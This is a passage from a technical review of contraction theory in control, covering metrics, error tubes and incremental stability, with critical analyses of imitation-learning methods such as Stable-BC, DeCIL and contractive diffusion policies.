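For the triangular matrix A of the first section, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), multiplying the second coordinate by 10 lowers the norm from 2.12 to 0.61. In the old coordinates the metric is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, so the overshoot factor is 10. The guarantee is that after k steps the Euclidean gap is at most 10 × 0.61ᵏ times its initial size. The largest growth A can actually cause is smaller:

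| Steps | Largest growth of a gap under A | Bound from the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 6.10 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

However good the long-run rate is, the bound still allows a gap to be six times larger after the first step, which matters for a drone flying next to a wall.

Both eigenvalue bounds on M are necessary, though Tran and colleagues point out that the 1998 definition did not state them explicitly. Without the lower bound, almost any system counts as contracting. For example, the map x → 2x doubles every gap at each step, but a metric that divides distances by 4ᵏ at step k makes every gap seem to halve. Without the upper bound, the overshoot could depend on when the trajectory started. With both bounds, Tran and colleagues prove that for smooth systems contraction is equivalent to exponential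 incremental stability, the property that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially up to a fixed overshoot factor.

The metric also explains why checking eigenvalues state by state can mislead, as the first section showed. Suppose a nonlinear model's Jacobian alternates between A and its transpose Aᵀ from one state to the next. Both have spectral radius 0.5, but the two-step product AAᵀ has rows (4.25, 1) and (1, 0.25), and its larger eigenvalue is about 4.49. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 2.12 per step on average, the most the spectral norm allows.

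Each matrix contracts by a factor of 0.61 in its own metric, which scales up the second coordinate for A and the first for Aᵀ. Contraction is lost when M switches between these metrics at every step, because Θ(xₖ₊₁)AΘ(xₖ)⁻¹ then has rows (5, 2) and (0, 0.05) and a norm of about 5.4. No other bounded metric gives contraction in this example, since the gap between trajectories grows. In continuous time, the term Ṁ accounts for the change in the metric.

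### The error tube

Contraction also limits the effect of disturbances. Let one trajectory follow ẋ = f(x, t) and another follow ẋ = f(x, t) + d(x, t), where the disturbance never exceeds size d. Let ℓ be the length, in the metric, of a curve joining the two. Contraction shrinks it at rate α, and the disturbance lengthens it by at most √m̄ d per unit of time:

ℓ̇ ≤ −αℓ + √m̄ d

Solving this and dividing by √m̲ to return to Euclidean distance gives

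‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ (ℓ(0)/√m̲) e^(−αt) + (d/α) √(m̄/m̲) (1 − e^(−αt))

Initial differences fade at rate α, leaving an error tube of radius (d/α)√(m̄/m̲) around the undisturbed trajectory. In one dimension with M = 1, the formula is exact for a constant push. For example, if a controller corrects speed errors at a rate of 2 per second and wind adds an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the speed settles 0.25 metres per second off target. For the spring, the formula gives a radius of about 3.5d, but a constant force d moves the mass by only d.

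The disturbance can be the error of a learned model. The tube then bounds the distance between the model's trajectory and the real one, provided that one of the two systems contracts. (An error that varies with the state also changes the Jacobian, so one system may contract when the other does not.)

For one-step maps the radius is

d √(m̄/m̲) / (1 − ρ)

This is the limit ε/(1 − L) from the rollout recursion, multiplied by the overshoot factor. The formula shows that the metric with the fastest contraction is not necessarily the best. Here is what happens to the matrix A, with one-step errors of 0.01, as the scaling of the second coordinate changes:

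| Scaling | ρ | Overshoot factor | Tube radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 100 | 2.04 |

A scaling of about 5 gives the smallest tube. Its radius is 0.19, about twice the 0.092 obtained by summing the norms of the powers of A. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe CV-STEM, which uses convex optimization to choose the metric with the smallest long-run bound.

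Some disturbances have no largest size. Gaussian noise occasionally gives a very large push, so no tube can hold with certainty. Tsukamoto and colleagues bound the average squared gap instead. For a constant metric and two trajectories with independent noise of strengths g₀ and g₁, the long-run bound is

(g₀² + g₁²)/(2α) × m̄/m̲

With α = 2, both strengths 0.5 and a Euclidean metric, this comes to 0.125. The probability that the gap exceeds 1 at any given moment is therefore at most 12.5 per cent. This is a weaker guarantee than a tube, because a long flight has many moments at which the gap could exceed 1. If the metric M varies with the state, it must also change smoothly enough and satisfy a stricter version of the inequality.

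The tube argument also covers moving targets. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues consider a system ẋ = f(x, θ), where θ is a parameter such as a commanded position. For each fixed θ, the system contracts at rate c to a different equilibrium. If f changes by at most ℓ per unit change in θ, the equilibrium moves at most ℓ/c times as fast as θ. In the long run, the trajectory lags the equilibrium by at most this speed divided by c, which is ℓ/c² times the speed of θ. For ẋ = 2(θ − x), with θ moving at one metre per second, this bound is half a metre, which equals the actual long-run lag. If the velocity of θ is known, the controller can add a correction that makes the lag decay to zero.

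### Why stability at a point is not enough

A Lyapunov function V(x) is a quantity that falls along every trajectory and reaches its minimum at the equilibrium, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It shows that trajectories reach the equilibrium, but it says nothing about whether two of them stay close on the way. Tsukamoto and colleagues use a system with two state variables to show the difference:

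ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂

The distance to the origin shrinks exactly like e^(−t), because the nonlinear terms cancel. But two trajectories that start close together on either side of (0, 3) initially separate, because ẋ₁ ≈ 2x₁ near that point. Their gap grows to about 2.5 times its initial size before it starts to shrink. If they start near (0, 10), it grows about 800-fold. No single overshoot factor holds over the whole plane, so no metric with finite bounds makes this system contract globally, even though the origin is globally exponentially stable. Within any fixed disc around the origin, the growth is bounded and the system does contract.

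A contracting system need not have an equilibrium. For example, all solutions of ẋ = −x + eᵗ approach each other at rate 1 while they go to infinity. If the dynamics do not depend on time and the system contracts on a complete region that trajectories never leave, Simpson-Porco and Bullo show that there is exactly one equilibrium and that every trajectory in the region converges to it. The distance to the equilibrium, measured in the metric, is a Lyapunov function near it. A system with two equilibria therefore cannot contract globally. Applying the result does not require knowing the equilibrium in advance, which is an advantage for a closed loop that contains a neural network.

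Exponential convergence is a strong requirement. Any two solutions of ẋ = −x³ approach each other, but very slowly near zero. A trajectory that starts at 1 takes about 50 time units to reach 0.1 and about 5,000 to reach 0.01. The slope of −x³ at zero is 0, so the system has no positive contraction rate α.

### When the inputs differ

Two runs of the same machine rarely receive the same actions. Suppose a one-step map contracts by ρ, in a constant metric, for every fixed input u, and changing u moves the next state by at most B times the size of the change, measured in that metric. The gap g between two runs with inputs uₖ and u′ₖ then satisfies

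gₖ₊₁ ≤ ρgₖ + B‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

Unrolling this gives the exponential incremental input-to-state stability that Simchowitz and colleagues use. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) draws the same conclusion for echo state networks, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed at random values. If two copies of a contracting network receive identical inputs, their states converge regardless of where they started.

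Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, gave a framework for properties of this kind that does not require exponential rates. In the general definition, the gap at step k is at most

β(initial gap, k) + γ(largest input difference)

where β rises with the initial gap and falls to zero as k grows, and γ rises from zero. An incremental Lyapunov function, which can certify the property, takes two states instead of one and falls as trajectories approach each other.

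Ordinary input-to-state stability is considerably weaker than the incremental version. It limits how far inputs can push the state from an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that nearby trajectories stay close. Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025), in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, give an example in the plane where the state shrinks by a factor c at each step and rotates by an angle θ, anticlockwise to the right of the vertical axis and clockwise to the left. The origin is exponentially stable regardless of the rotations. With c = 0.99 and θ = 0.1 radians, two trajectories that start at (0.001, −1) and (−0.001, −1) travel up opposite sides of the circle, and the gap between them grows from 0.002 to 1.70 after 16 steps. Both converge to the origin, but a robot arm that took the wrong side could hit something on the way.

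Pfrommer and colleagues also connect the incremental property to reinforcement learning, which uses value functions rather than Lyapunov functions. They use a variant in which only one of the two trajectories receives input perturbations. For a Lipschitz policy, they prove that this variant is equivalent to a smoothness condition on value functions, provided that the condition holds for every reward in a sufficiently varied family. The condition limits how much a small change in the state or the action can change the value, and the limit depends on how fast the effect of a perturbation fades. A family with one reward per coordinate of the state, equal to that coordinate, is enough. A single reward is not, because the policy could be unstable in a direction that doesn't affect that reward.

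### Guarantees that hold only in a region

For real machines the inequality usually holds only at some states. The argument with the moving curve then requires every point on the curve to stay where the inequality holds, including the points between the two trajectories, which no physical system visits. Simpson-Porco and Bullo give conditions under which the argument works. The region must be forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it, and solutions must exist for all future time instead of diverging in finite time.

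The region should ideally also be geodesically convex, meaning that the shortest curve between any two of its points, as measured by the metric M, stays inside it. This is ordinary convexity when M is constant, because the shortest curves are then straight lines. If M varies, the curves can bend, so a region that is convex in the ordinary sense may not be geodesically convex.

Simpson-Porco and Bullo relax this last condition. They require only that any two points in the region can be joined by a curve inside it that is at most K times as long as the distance between them. The bound on the gap is then multiplied by K. In an L-shaped room with the Euclidean metric, K is √2, because the worst detour goes around the inner corner. The cut ring from the first section has no finite K, because two points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily close, but any curve joining them inside the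 region must go around the ring.

Disturbances can push a trajectory out of the region where the system contracts, and the tube formula then no longer applies. Consider ẋ = −x + x³ + d with a constant d, starting from zero. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope of the right side is at most −0.25, so the system contracts at rate 0.25 and the formula gives a tube of radius 4d around zero. With d = 0.1, the radius is 0.4, so the tube fits inside the region, the trajectory cannot leave, and the bound holds. With d = 0.2, the radius is 0.8, so the tube extends past the region and there is no guarantee, although the trajectory settles near 0.21. With d = 0.4, the trajectory passes 0.5 and escapes to infinity. Using a regional contraction rate therefore requires checking that the tube, including the initial overshoot, fits inside the region.

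Simpson-Porco and Bullo note that no system can contract globally on a compact manifold (a closed and bounded curved space such as a circle or a sphere), whatever the metric. A drone's orientations form such a space. For example, suppose a controller turns a drone to face north by the shorter way round. Two drones that face slightly to either side of due south will turn in opposite directions, so their headings move apart. A contraction guarantee that includes orientation can therefore cover only a limited range of orientations.

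Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, obtained such a guarantee for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They trained a policy and a metric together and verified the contraction inequality over a whole box of states, whereas earlier methods often checked only sampled points. Their method bounds each entry of a ten-by-ten matrix with an interval that holds for every state in the box. It then checks 1,024 combinations of interval endpoints, which cover the worst cases among the more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. Training took less than ten minutes after compilation.

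The definition of a contraction region does not require trajectories to stay inside it. The distance bound applies to two trajectories only while both, and the shortest curve between them, lie in the box. To guarantee the bound for a whole flight, an engineer must also show that the drone stays in the box, for example by planning a path far enough from the edges that the whole error tube fits inside.

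## Can a training penalty make a policy contract?

Harapanahalli and colleagues verified a policy over a whole region. A simpler approach is to train the policy by behaviour cloning and add a loss penalty that lowers some measure of instability at the recorded states. Whether two runs of the robot then approach each other depends on what the penalty measures. In several published methods, something other than the robot's motion contracts.

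### Penalising unstable eigenvalues

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) divides the state into the robot's own state x, such as the position of a paddle in air hockey, and the environment's state y, such as the position of the puck. They evolve as ẋ = f(x, a) and ẏ = g(x, y, a), where the policy picks the action a = π(x, y). The robot's dynamics f must be known, but the environment's dynamics g can be unknown.

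Take a recorded state (x, y) and a nearby state (x′, y′) that the robot meets when it runs alone. Let z be the list of differences, x′ − x followed by y′ − y. Subtracting the two sets of equations and keeping only first-order terms gives

ż = Az

where A consists of four blocks:

| | Effect of a shift in x | Effect of a shift in y |
|---|---|---|
| On ẋ | A₁ = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂x) | A₂ = (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂y) |
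| On ẏ | ∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂a)(∂π/∂x) | ∂g/∂y + (∂g/∂a)(∂π/∂y) |

Each block has a part that involves the policy, because a shifted state leads to a different action. Training can therefore change A. If A were constant, z would decay to zero from every start exactly when all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. Mehta and colleagues compute A at every recorded state and minimise

Σ [ ‖a − π(x, y)‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, Re μᵢ) ]

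The outer sum runs over the recorded states, μᵢ are the eigenvalues of A, Re is the real part, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. The second term, the penalty, is zero if no eigenvalue has a positive real part.

For example, suppose a drone's state is its height and vertical speed, and the policy controls its vertical acceleration. If the policy brakes at 1 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed, but accelerates upwards by 1 m/s² for every metre the drone is too high, A has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 0.62 and −1.62, so the penalty is 0.62λ. If the policy instead accelerates downwards by the same amount, the rows are (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the real parts of the eigenvalues are both −0.5, and the penalty is zero. This second system is the damped spring of the previous section, which contracts in a suitable metric but not in the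 Euclidean distance. An advantage of using eigenvalues is that they allow this system, which a penalty on the Euclidean condition would have rejected.

The disadvantage is that each recorded state is tested separately. As the previous section showed, a sequence of matrices can produce growth even if each one passes an eigenvalue test, and A changes along a demonstration. A deviation can also grow temporarily under a single matrix that passes. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 20) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues equal to −1, yet a deviation of one centimetre can grow to more than seven centimetres before it shrinks.

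The penalty on an eigenvalue vanishes once its real part reaches zero, where a deviation doesn't shrink, so the loss doesn't enforce a positive contraction rate. Also, if the robot cannot influence its environment, the lower-left block of A is zero, so the eigenvalues of A are those of A₁ together with those of ∂g/∂y, and no policy can change those of ∂g/∂y. For a puck that rolls freely, the eigenvalues of ∂g/∂y are zero, since a puck that starts five centimetres to one side stays five centimetres to one side.

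### When the environment's dynamics are unknown

Without g, only the top row of the table can be computed. Mehta and colleagues then assume that the environment never differs from the recorded one by more than ε, and try to limit the robot's own deviation. The loss becomes

Σ [ ‖a − π(x, y)‖² + λ₁‖A₂‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ max(0, Re μᵢ) ]

where μᵢ are now the eigenvalues of A₁. The reasoning is that a stable A₁ makes the robot's own deviations die out, while a small A₂ limits how much the environment's deviations disturb the robot. They support it with a bound on the deviation after time t:

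(‖A₂‖ε/‖A₁‖) (e^(‖A₁‖t) − 1)

This bound grows exponentially even when A₁ is stable. Suppose a paddle at position x moves along a line, y is the place where the puck will arrive, and the policy sets the paddle's velocity to 3(y − x). Then A₁ = −3 and A₂ = 3. If the puck arrives five centimetres from where it did in the demonstration, the paddle's deviation from the demonstration is 5(1 − e^(−3t)) centimetres, which never exceeds five.

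| Time | Actual deviation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.9 cm | 17 cm |
| 1 s | 4.8 cm | 95 cm |
| 2 s | 5.0 cm | 20 m |
| 5 s | 5.0 cm | 163 km |

The last step of the derivation causes the problem by replacing the norm of e^(A₁t) with e^(‖A₁‖t). The norm of −3 is 3, so this step loses the minus sign that makes the system stable, and a policy that corrects deviations more strongly gets a worse bound. The derivation also treats A₁ as constant and drops the effect of the initial deviation.

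The earlier sections give a better bound. It uses the one-sided Lipschitz constant of A₁, which can be negative, unlike an ordinary Lipschitz constant. If this constant is −c throughout, the deviation caused by the environment's shift is at most ‖A₂‖ε/c, which is exactly five centimetres for the paddle. But the eigenvalue penalty doesn't control this constant. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 20) and (0, −1) has a one-sided Lipschitz constant of +9, even though both its eigenvalues are −1.

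### Stability against the task

Mehta and colleagues point out that stability can conflict with performance. In the version with known dynamics, a stable robot may settle at rest instead of finishing the task, because A contains only derivatives of the policy, and adding a constant to the policy's output leaves them unchanged. A policy that flies forward at one metre per second and corrects sideways errors gets the same penalty as one that hovers and corrects sideways errors, so only the behaviour-cloning term distinguishes them.

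When the dynamics are unknown, the penalty on A₂ creates a second conflict, because it is zero for a policy that ignores the environment. A paddle controlled by such a policy would repeat the demonstrated motion regardless of the puck, and in the example above it would miss by five centimetres. A good player would deviate from the demonstration to hit the puck, but the bound counts that deviation as an error.

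Obstacles cause a third problem. Two drones on slightly different sides of an obstacle's centre line should fly around opposite sides, and a policy that makes their paths converge there would fly both into the obstacle. Similarly, a car at an intersection must either go first or wait. In such places an expert's closed loop separates neighbouring states, so a policy that copies the expert well incurs the penalty. Mehta and colleagues weight the terms against each other to handle the conflicts they describe, so training doesn't guarantee that the stability condition holds at any particular state.

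### Driving, flying and air hockey

Their first experiment simulated a car crossing an intersection while another simulated driver crossed from a different direction. Each demonstration gave 20 state-action pairs. The cost fell as the car progressed towards its goal and rose as it got closer to the other car. They tested four methods over 100 trials each: plain behaviour cloning, Stable-BC, CCIL (which uses a learned dynamics model to generate extra training data), and CCIL combined with Stable-BC. The tests covered the training conditions, another driver who ignored the robot car, and starting positions outside the training region. Stable-BC had lower costs than behaviour cloning and CCIL in all three, and adding CCIL to it made almost no difference. In one example, the behaviour-cloning car got stuck in the middle of the intersection, while the Stable-BC car let the other driver pass and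 then crossed.

Shen, Peng and Huang (2025), in *Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning*, reran the first two conditions and published the scores, where higher is better. With two demonstrations, Stable-BC scored 10.7 against 7.0 for behaviour cloning under training conditions, and 12.3 against 7.7 with the self-centred driver. With 50 demonstrations, the scores were closer, at 14.9 against 14.1 under training conditions and 17.3 against 16.6 with the self-centred driver.

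In Mehta and colleagues' second experiment, a simulated quadrotor with a six-number state (position and velocity) had to fly across a room with seven fixed spherical obstacles. They used the version of Stable-BC for known dynamics. They trained each method ten times and flew each trained policy 100 times, adding random noise to its actions. Stable-BC reached high success rates with fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning or DART, which perturbs the expert during the demonstrations so that the data include corrections. In the third experiment, a proof of concept, a point had to move to a goal shown only as a white pixel in a 21 × 21 image. An autoencoder compressed each image to ten numbers before the policy received it. Stable-BC finished closer to the goal than behaviour cloning in 25 trials.

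In the air-hockey experiment, ten people each controlled a real robot arm remotely for about two and a half minutes, which gave about 3,000 state-action pairs per person. Mehta and colleagues trained separate policies on 15, 60 and 120 seconds of each person's data. They tested each policy ten times, counting how many times in a row the robot hit the puck against the far side of the table, up to a limit of 25. Stable-BC made significantly more hits at all three amounts of data. With 1,200 seconds of data combined from all ten people, both methods performed about equally well, although Stable-BC still changed direction less often per hit.

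In all four experiments the penalty improved results mainly when there was little data, which is useful because demonstrations are expensive. But Mehta and colleagues did not report the eigenvalues of the trained policies, check whether runs from different starts converged, or test the two penalties separately. The penalty on A₂ makes the policy smoother, and this alone could explain part of the improvement, including the steadier motion of the arm.

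### Smoother is not the same as more stable

Other methods penalise the policy's sensitivity directly. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) starts from a penalty on differences between the policy's predictions at neighbouring expert states. The paper shows that the penalty lowers the learned policy's variance and concludes that it also improves closed-loop stability.

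That conclusion depends on the system. The toy system from the first section, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + aₜ, is stable only if the policy's slope lies between −2.2 and −0.2. The expert's policy, a = 1 − 0.7x, has slope −0.7. A smoothness penalty pulls the slope towards zero, and if it reaches −0.1, the closed loop multiplies gaps by 1.1 at each step. A constant action, the smoothest possible policy, leaves the system as unstable as it was without a policy. Stability depends on the slope of the closed loop, which A₁ measures and a smoothness penalty does not.

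*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a group that includes a Stable-BC author, raises a related objection. Penalties on the size of the policy's Jacobian reduce the policy's response to everything, including changes it should respond to, such as a shift in the target object. In the paper's simulations, policies trained with such penalties often performed worse than plain behaviour cloning.

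Their alternative, InneR, trains a policy to ignore the same directions in state space at nearby states. For a policy Jacobian J, the matrix JᵀJ measures how strongly the action responds to a change in each direction. InneR averages this matrix over a group of similar states and penalises its smallest eigenvalues. Suppose the state consists of the positions of a target and some clutter, the action is a single number, and the Jacobians at two neighbouring states are (3, 0.2) and (3, −0.2). The average of JᵀJ is then diagonal with entries 9 and 0.04. InneR penalises the 0.04, which pushes the response to the clutter towards zero and leaves the response to the target alone. A penalty on the norm would mostly shrink the 3. On three manipulation tasks with a real robot arm, InneR raised a policy's average success rate from 18 to 57 per cent. However, it uses no information about the dynamics,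 so the penalty does not depend on whether a response is stabilising or destabilising.

### Denoising in place of Jacobians

Stable-BC needs Jacobians and their eigenvalues during training, which takes a lot of computation when the state is large. Shen and colleagues proposed DeCIL, which avoids computing them and trains two networks. The first, f, predicts the next state from the current state. Because f receives no action, it models the closed loop that the expert creates. The second, g, takes the current state x and a noisy copy y of the next state, and returns a cleaned next state and an action.

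During training, y is the recorded next state plus Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and g learns to remove the noise and reproduce the expert's action. At run time, f predicts the next state, g denoises that prediction and outputs an action, and the robot executes it.

The link to Jacobians comes from expanding g for small noise. If g returns the correct next state when there is no noise, then

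g(x, xₜ₊₁ + η) ≈ xₜ₊₁ + Jη

where J is the Jacobian of the cleaned state with respect to the noisy input. The average squared error is therefore the average of ‖Jη‖², or ηᵀJᵀJη. The coordinates of the noise are independent and have variance σ², so the off-diagonal terms average to zero, and what remains is

σ² × (sum of the squared entries of J) = σ²‖J‖_F²

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Training a network to remove noise penalises its sensitivity to the noisy input without computing the Jacobian.

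Shen and colleagues go further and try to prove, in an appendix, that the Lipschitz constant of g with respect to y is below 1. Their argument shows only that training pushes the Frobenius norm down, and a norm that falls from 5 to 1.5 still allows expansion. The training loss would give a rough test, because the Frobenius norm is below 1 on average over the data if the squared error, summed over the state's coordinates, is below σ². In the main text, they acknowledge that strict contraction may not hold everywhere.

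### What the denoiser can and cannot contract

A small sensitivity to y would not be enough anyway, because a deviation also enters through x. For the combined map from the current state to the cleaned next state, the chain rule gives

J_h = J_x + J_y J_f

where J_x and J_y are the Jacobians of g with respect to its two inputs and J_f is the Jacobian of the first network. Shen and colleagues argue that J_x is small because g makes only small corrections to y. But a small correction can still change steeply with x. And if J_y is close to zero, g has to get its answer from x.

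If the expert is deterministic, the next state is always F(x) for some function F, and g can output F(x) regardless of y. This makes both the denoising loss and J_y zero. The combined map is then F, which the first network had already learned.

A linear example shows that other solutions do no better. Let the expert's closed loop be F(x) = 1.2x, and let g(x, y) = px + qy. Without noise, g is correct only if p + 1.2q = 1.2. The noise adds an error of q²σ², so training drives q to zero and p to 1.2. But the combined map is x → (p + 1.2q)x = 1.2x for every p and q that satisfy the condition. In general, wherever g is correct without noise, its combined Jacobian along the demonstrated states must equal the Jacobian of F, so if the expert's trajectories spread apart, the combined map spreads them apart too.

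Any gain must therefore come from directions that the demonstrations do not cover. Expert trajectories usually fill only a thin part of the state space, and the data don't determine F just outside it. Adding noise to y gives the denoiser many next states slightly off the demonstrated path, and it learns to return them to the path. The guarantee is incomplete even in these directions, because training never adds noise to x, while a robot that has drifted off the path has errors in both x and the predicted next state.

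Shen and colleagues measured this effect on a simple sine curve. They added a small fixed amount of noise to the current state and measured the ratio of the next state's error with the denoiser to its error without it. The ratio was below 1 for every training noise level they tried, and lowest at about σ = 0.1. It rose again at higher levels, which they attribute to the network relying more on x, consistent with the argument above. A ratio below 1 means that the denoiser reduces the error compared with f alone, but the next state's error may still be larger than the noise that caused it.

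The last step is to relate the prediction to the robot, which carries out the predicted action and may not reach the predicted state. Shen and colleagues bound the difference between the predicted and actual states by the training errors in state and action, with the action error multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the real system with respect to the action. If the combined map contracted with factor ρ and this difference never exceeded δ, the robot would stay within δ/(1 − ρ) of the path, by the recursion from the rollout section. However, the training errors are measured only at states in the demonstrations, and δ matters most when the robot has left those states.

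### Results under noise

Shen and colleagues tested DeCIL on simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, a standard benchmark, with ten demonstrations per task and increasing amounts of noise in the state. They also ran Stable-BC on these tasks. The table shows the mean rewards without noise and at the highest noise level, 0.002:

| Task | Noise | Behaviour cloning | Stable-BC | DeCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
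| Drawer Close | none | 4,253 | 4,248 | 4,378 |
| Drawer Close | highest | 824 | 927 | 4,002 |
| Button Press | none | 3,317 | 3,130 | 2,984 |
| Button Press | highest | 1,266 | 1,249 | 1,862 |
| Coffee Pull | none | 2,765 | 2,655 | 2,150 |
| Coffee Pull | highest | 2,502 | 2,392 | 2,366 |

On Drawer Close, DeCIL kept almost all of its reward while the other methods lost most of theirs. On Button Press it was worse without noise and better with it. Shen and colleagues report little benefit on Coffee Pull, but its mean there was below that of behaviour cloning at all five noise levels. The differences are mostly no larger than the standard deviations, which are around 400.

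A network trained to predict the next state and the action together, but without denoising, quickly got worse at Drawer Close and Button Press as noise increased, so the denoising itself accounts for the robustness. This is good evidence that denoising protects a policy from noisy state readings, but it doesn't show that the closed loop contracts, because a policy can filter out sensor noise without bringing two real trajectories closer together.

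Stable-BC's scores on these tasks were within the noise of plain behaviour cloning. The order was reversed on the intersection task, which has a much smaller state. With two demonstrations under training conditions, DeCIL scored 9.0, above behaviour cloning but below Stable-BC. With five, it scored 10.8, slightly below behaviour cloning at 11.1.

### Contraction inside a diffusion policy

Diffusion policies generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps while the observed state stays fixed. Two runs from the same state can produce different actions because they start from different noise, and errors can accumulate over the steps. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty intended to make the refinement contract, so that nearby starting points lead to similar actions.

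Here the sequence of candidate actions contracts within a single decision, during which the robot does not move. If refinement contracts perfectly, so that every random start leads to the same action, the policy is an ordinary function of the state, and the closed loop can still be unstable. For example, a policy whose refinement always arrives at a = 0 contracts perfectly but does nothing to stabilise the toy system 1.2x + a. In the error recursion, the penalty can reduce the new error ε at each step, because random variation and numerical errors in the action act like a disturbance, but it does not reduce the factor L by which old errors grow.

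The derivation also has a problem with its sign. For the standard noise schedule that they use, the refinement follows

da/dt = r(t) (n(a, s, t)/σₜ − a)

where r(t) is positive, n is the network's estimate of the noise in the candidate action a, s is the state, and σₜ is the noise level. Take an action with one dimension and let J be the slope of n with respect to a. The slope of the right side is then r(J/σₜ − 1). Abyaneh and colleagues apply the usual contraction condition and require this slope to be negative, so J must be below σₜ. But refinement runs backwards, from t = 1 (pure noise) to t = 0 (the final action). Gaps that would shrink as t increases grow as t decreases, so refinement contracts when J is above σₜ.

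A simple case confirms this. If the expert always takes the same action in some state, the correct noise estimate has slope 1/σₜ, which is greater than σₜ because σₜ is below 1. Refinement leads every starting point to that one action. This is the strongest possible contraction, but the paper's condition classes it as expansion. An appendix to the paper that treats refinement in discrete steps also gives a formula in which the gap shrinks as J grows.

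The penalty used in most of the experiments is the Frobenius norm of the symmetric part of the Jacobian plus 0.1 times the identity, which pulls every eigenvalue of the symmetric part towards −0.1. Applied to the noise estimate as written, this penalty pushes away from contraction. The paper is not entirely clear about which Jacobian the code penalised. One passage describes computing it through the predicted final action, and shrinking the slope of that prediction does make refinement contract. In the paper's toy example, actions also gather near the centres of the data clusters, as contraction would produce.

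The alternative penalty estimates the largest eigenvalue by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so if the eigenvalues were −5 and 0.5, it would return −5 and the penalty would miss the positive one.

The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, which show moderate gains. On 14 simulated tasks in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour with rewards, the average normalised score was 65.7, against 61.2 for the method that Abyaneh and colleagues extended. The largest gain over that method was on a kitchen task, from 32.9 to 51.0, and on several other tasks the scores were equal or slightly lower. On eight simulated manipulation tasks learned from human demonstrations, the average success rate rose from 64 to 78 per cent with one network architecture,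 and from 88 to 90 per cent with another when compared with a standard diffusion policy. The advantage was larger with only a tenth of the training data. In 20 runs of each of four tasks on a real arm, the contractive policy solved three tasks and had a higher success rate than its baseline.

The penalty weight was tuned separately for each task, and the best-performing values ranged from 0.001 to 100. Too large a weight lowered performance, perhaps partly because a strongly contracting refinement tends to merge distinct options. If demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, a policy that contracts everything to one action could aim straight at the obstacle.

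### Making a policy agree with a dynamics model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment*, also use contraction within a single decision. Their policy chooses an action partly from a predicted future camera image, but their dynamics model needs that action to predict the image.

The policy and the dynamics model both start from noise and refine their outputs over ten steps. At each step, the policy uses the latest predicted future, and the dynamics model uses the latest candidate action. The result should be an action and a predicted future that are consistent with each other. Such a future is a fixed point of the map that feeds a predicted future to the policy and the resulting action to the dynamics model.

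Let τ be the progress of the refinement, from 0 to 1. At each step, a network estimates its final output by adding (1 − τ) times its current velocity, which is the rate at which refinement is changing the sample, to the current sample. If the policy's velocity changes by at most L_π per unit change in the predicted future, its estimated action changes by at most (1 − τ)L_π. The same holds for the dynamics model, with a constant L_f. Applying one after the other gives a map with Lipschitz constant at most

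(1 − τ)² L_π L_f

If L_πL_f is below 1, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point at each τ. The contraction constant falls to a quarter of its initial value by τ = 1/2. The actual algorithm updates both estimates at once instead of one after the other. Lee and colleagues prove that this version also contracts, in a rescaled distance, with the larger constant (1 − τ)√(L_πL_f).

They measured L_πL_f at the start of refinement on four simulated tasks:

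| Task | L_πL_f | √(L_πL_f) |
|---|---|---|
| PushCube | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| DrawTriangle | 0.151 | 0.39 |
| PickCube | 0.307 | 0.55 |
| StackCube | 0.419 | 0.65 |

All the estimates are below 1, but they are lower bounds on the worst-case response. For each of 200 states, Lee and colleagues tried eight random directions and three step sizes and took the largest response, then averaged these maxima over the states. Averaging hides the worst states, and random directions in a high-dimensional space rarely come close to the steepest one.

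The theorem also implies little about how the robot moves, because it holds the current observation fixed, and each new observation starts a new iteration with a new fixed point. How far the fixed point shifts between two nearby observations depends on how sensitive the map is to the observation. The iteration can multiply that sensitivity by up to 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the contraction constant. This factor is about 1.7 for κ = 0.419. Two nearby observations can therefore lead to actions that drive the robot's trajectories apart, even though the iteration converges quickly each time. Agreement between the two networks also doesn't make them right. The bound on the distance to the expert's action keeps a term proportional to the networks' errors, however many steps the refinement takes.

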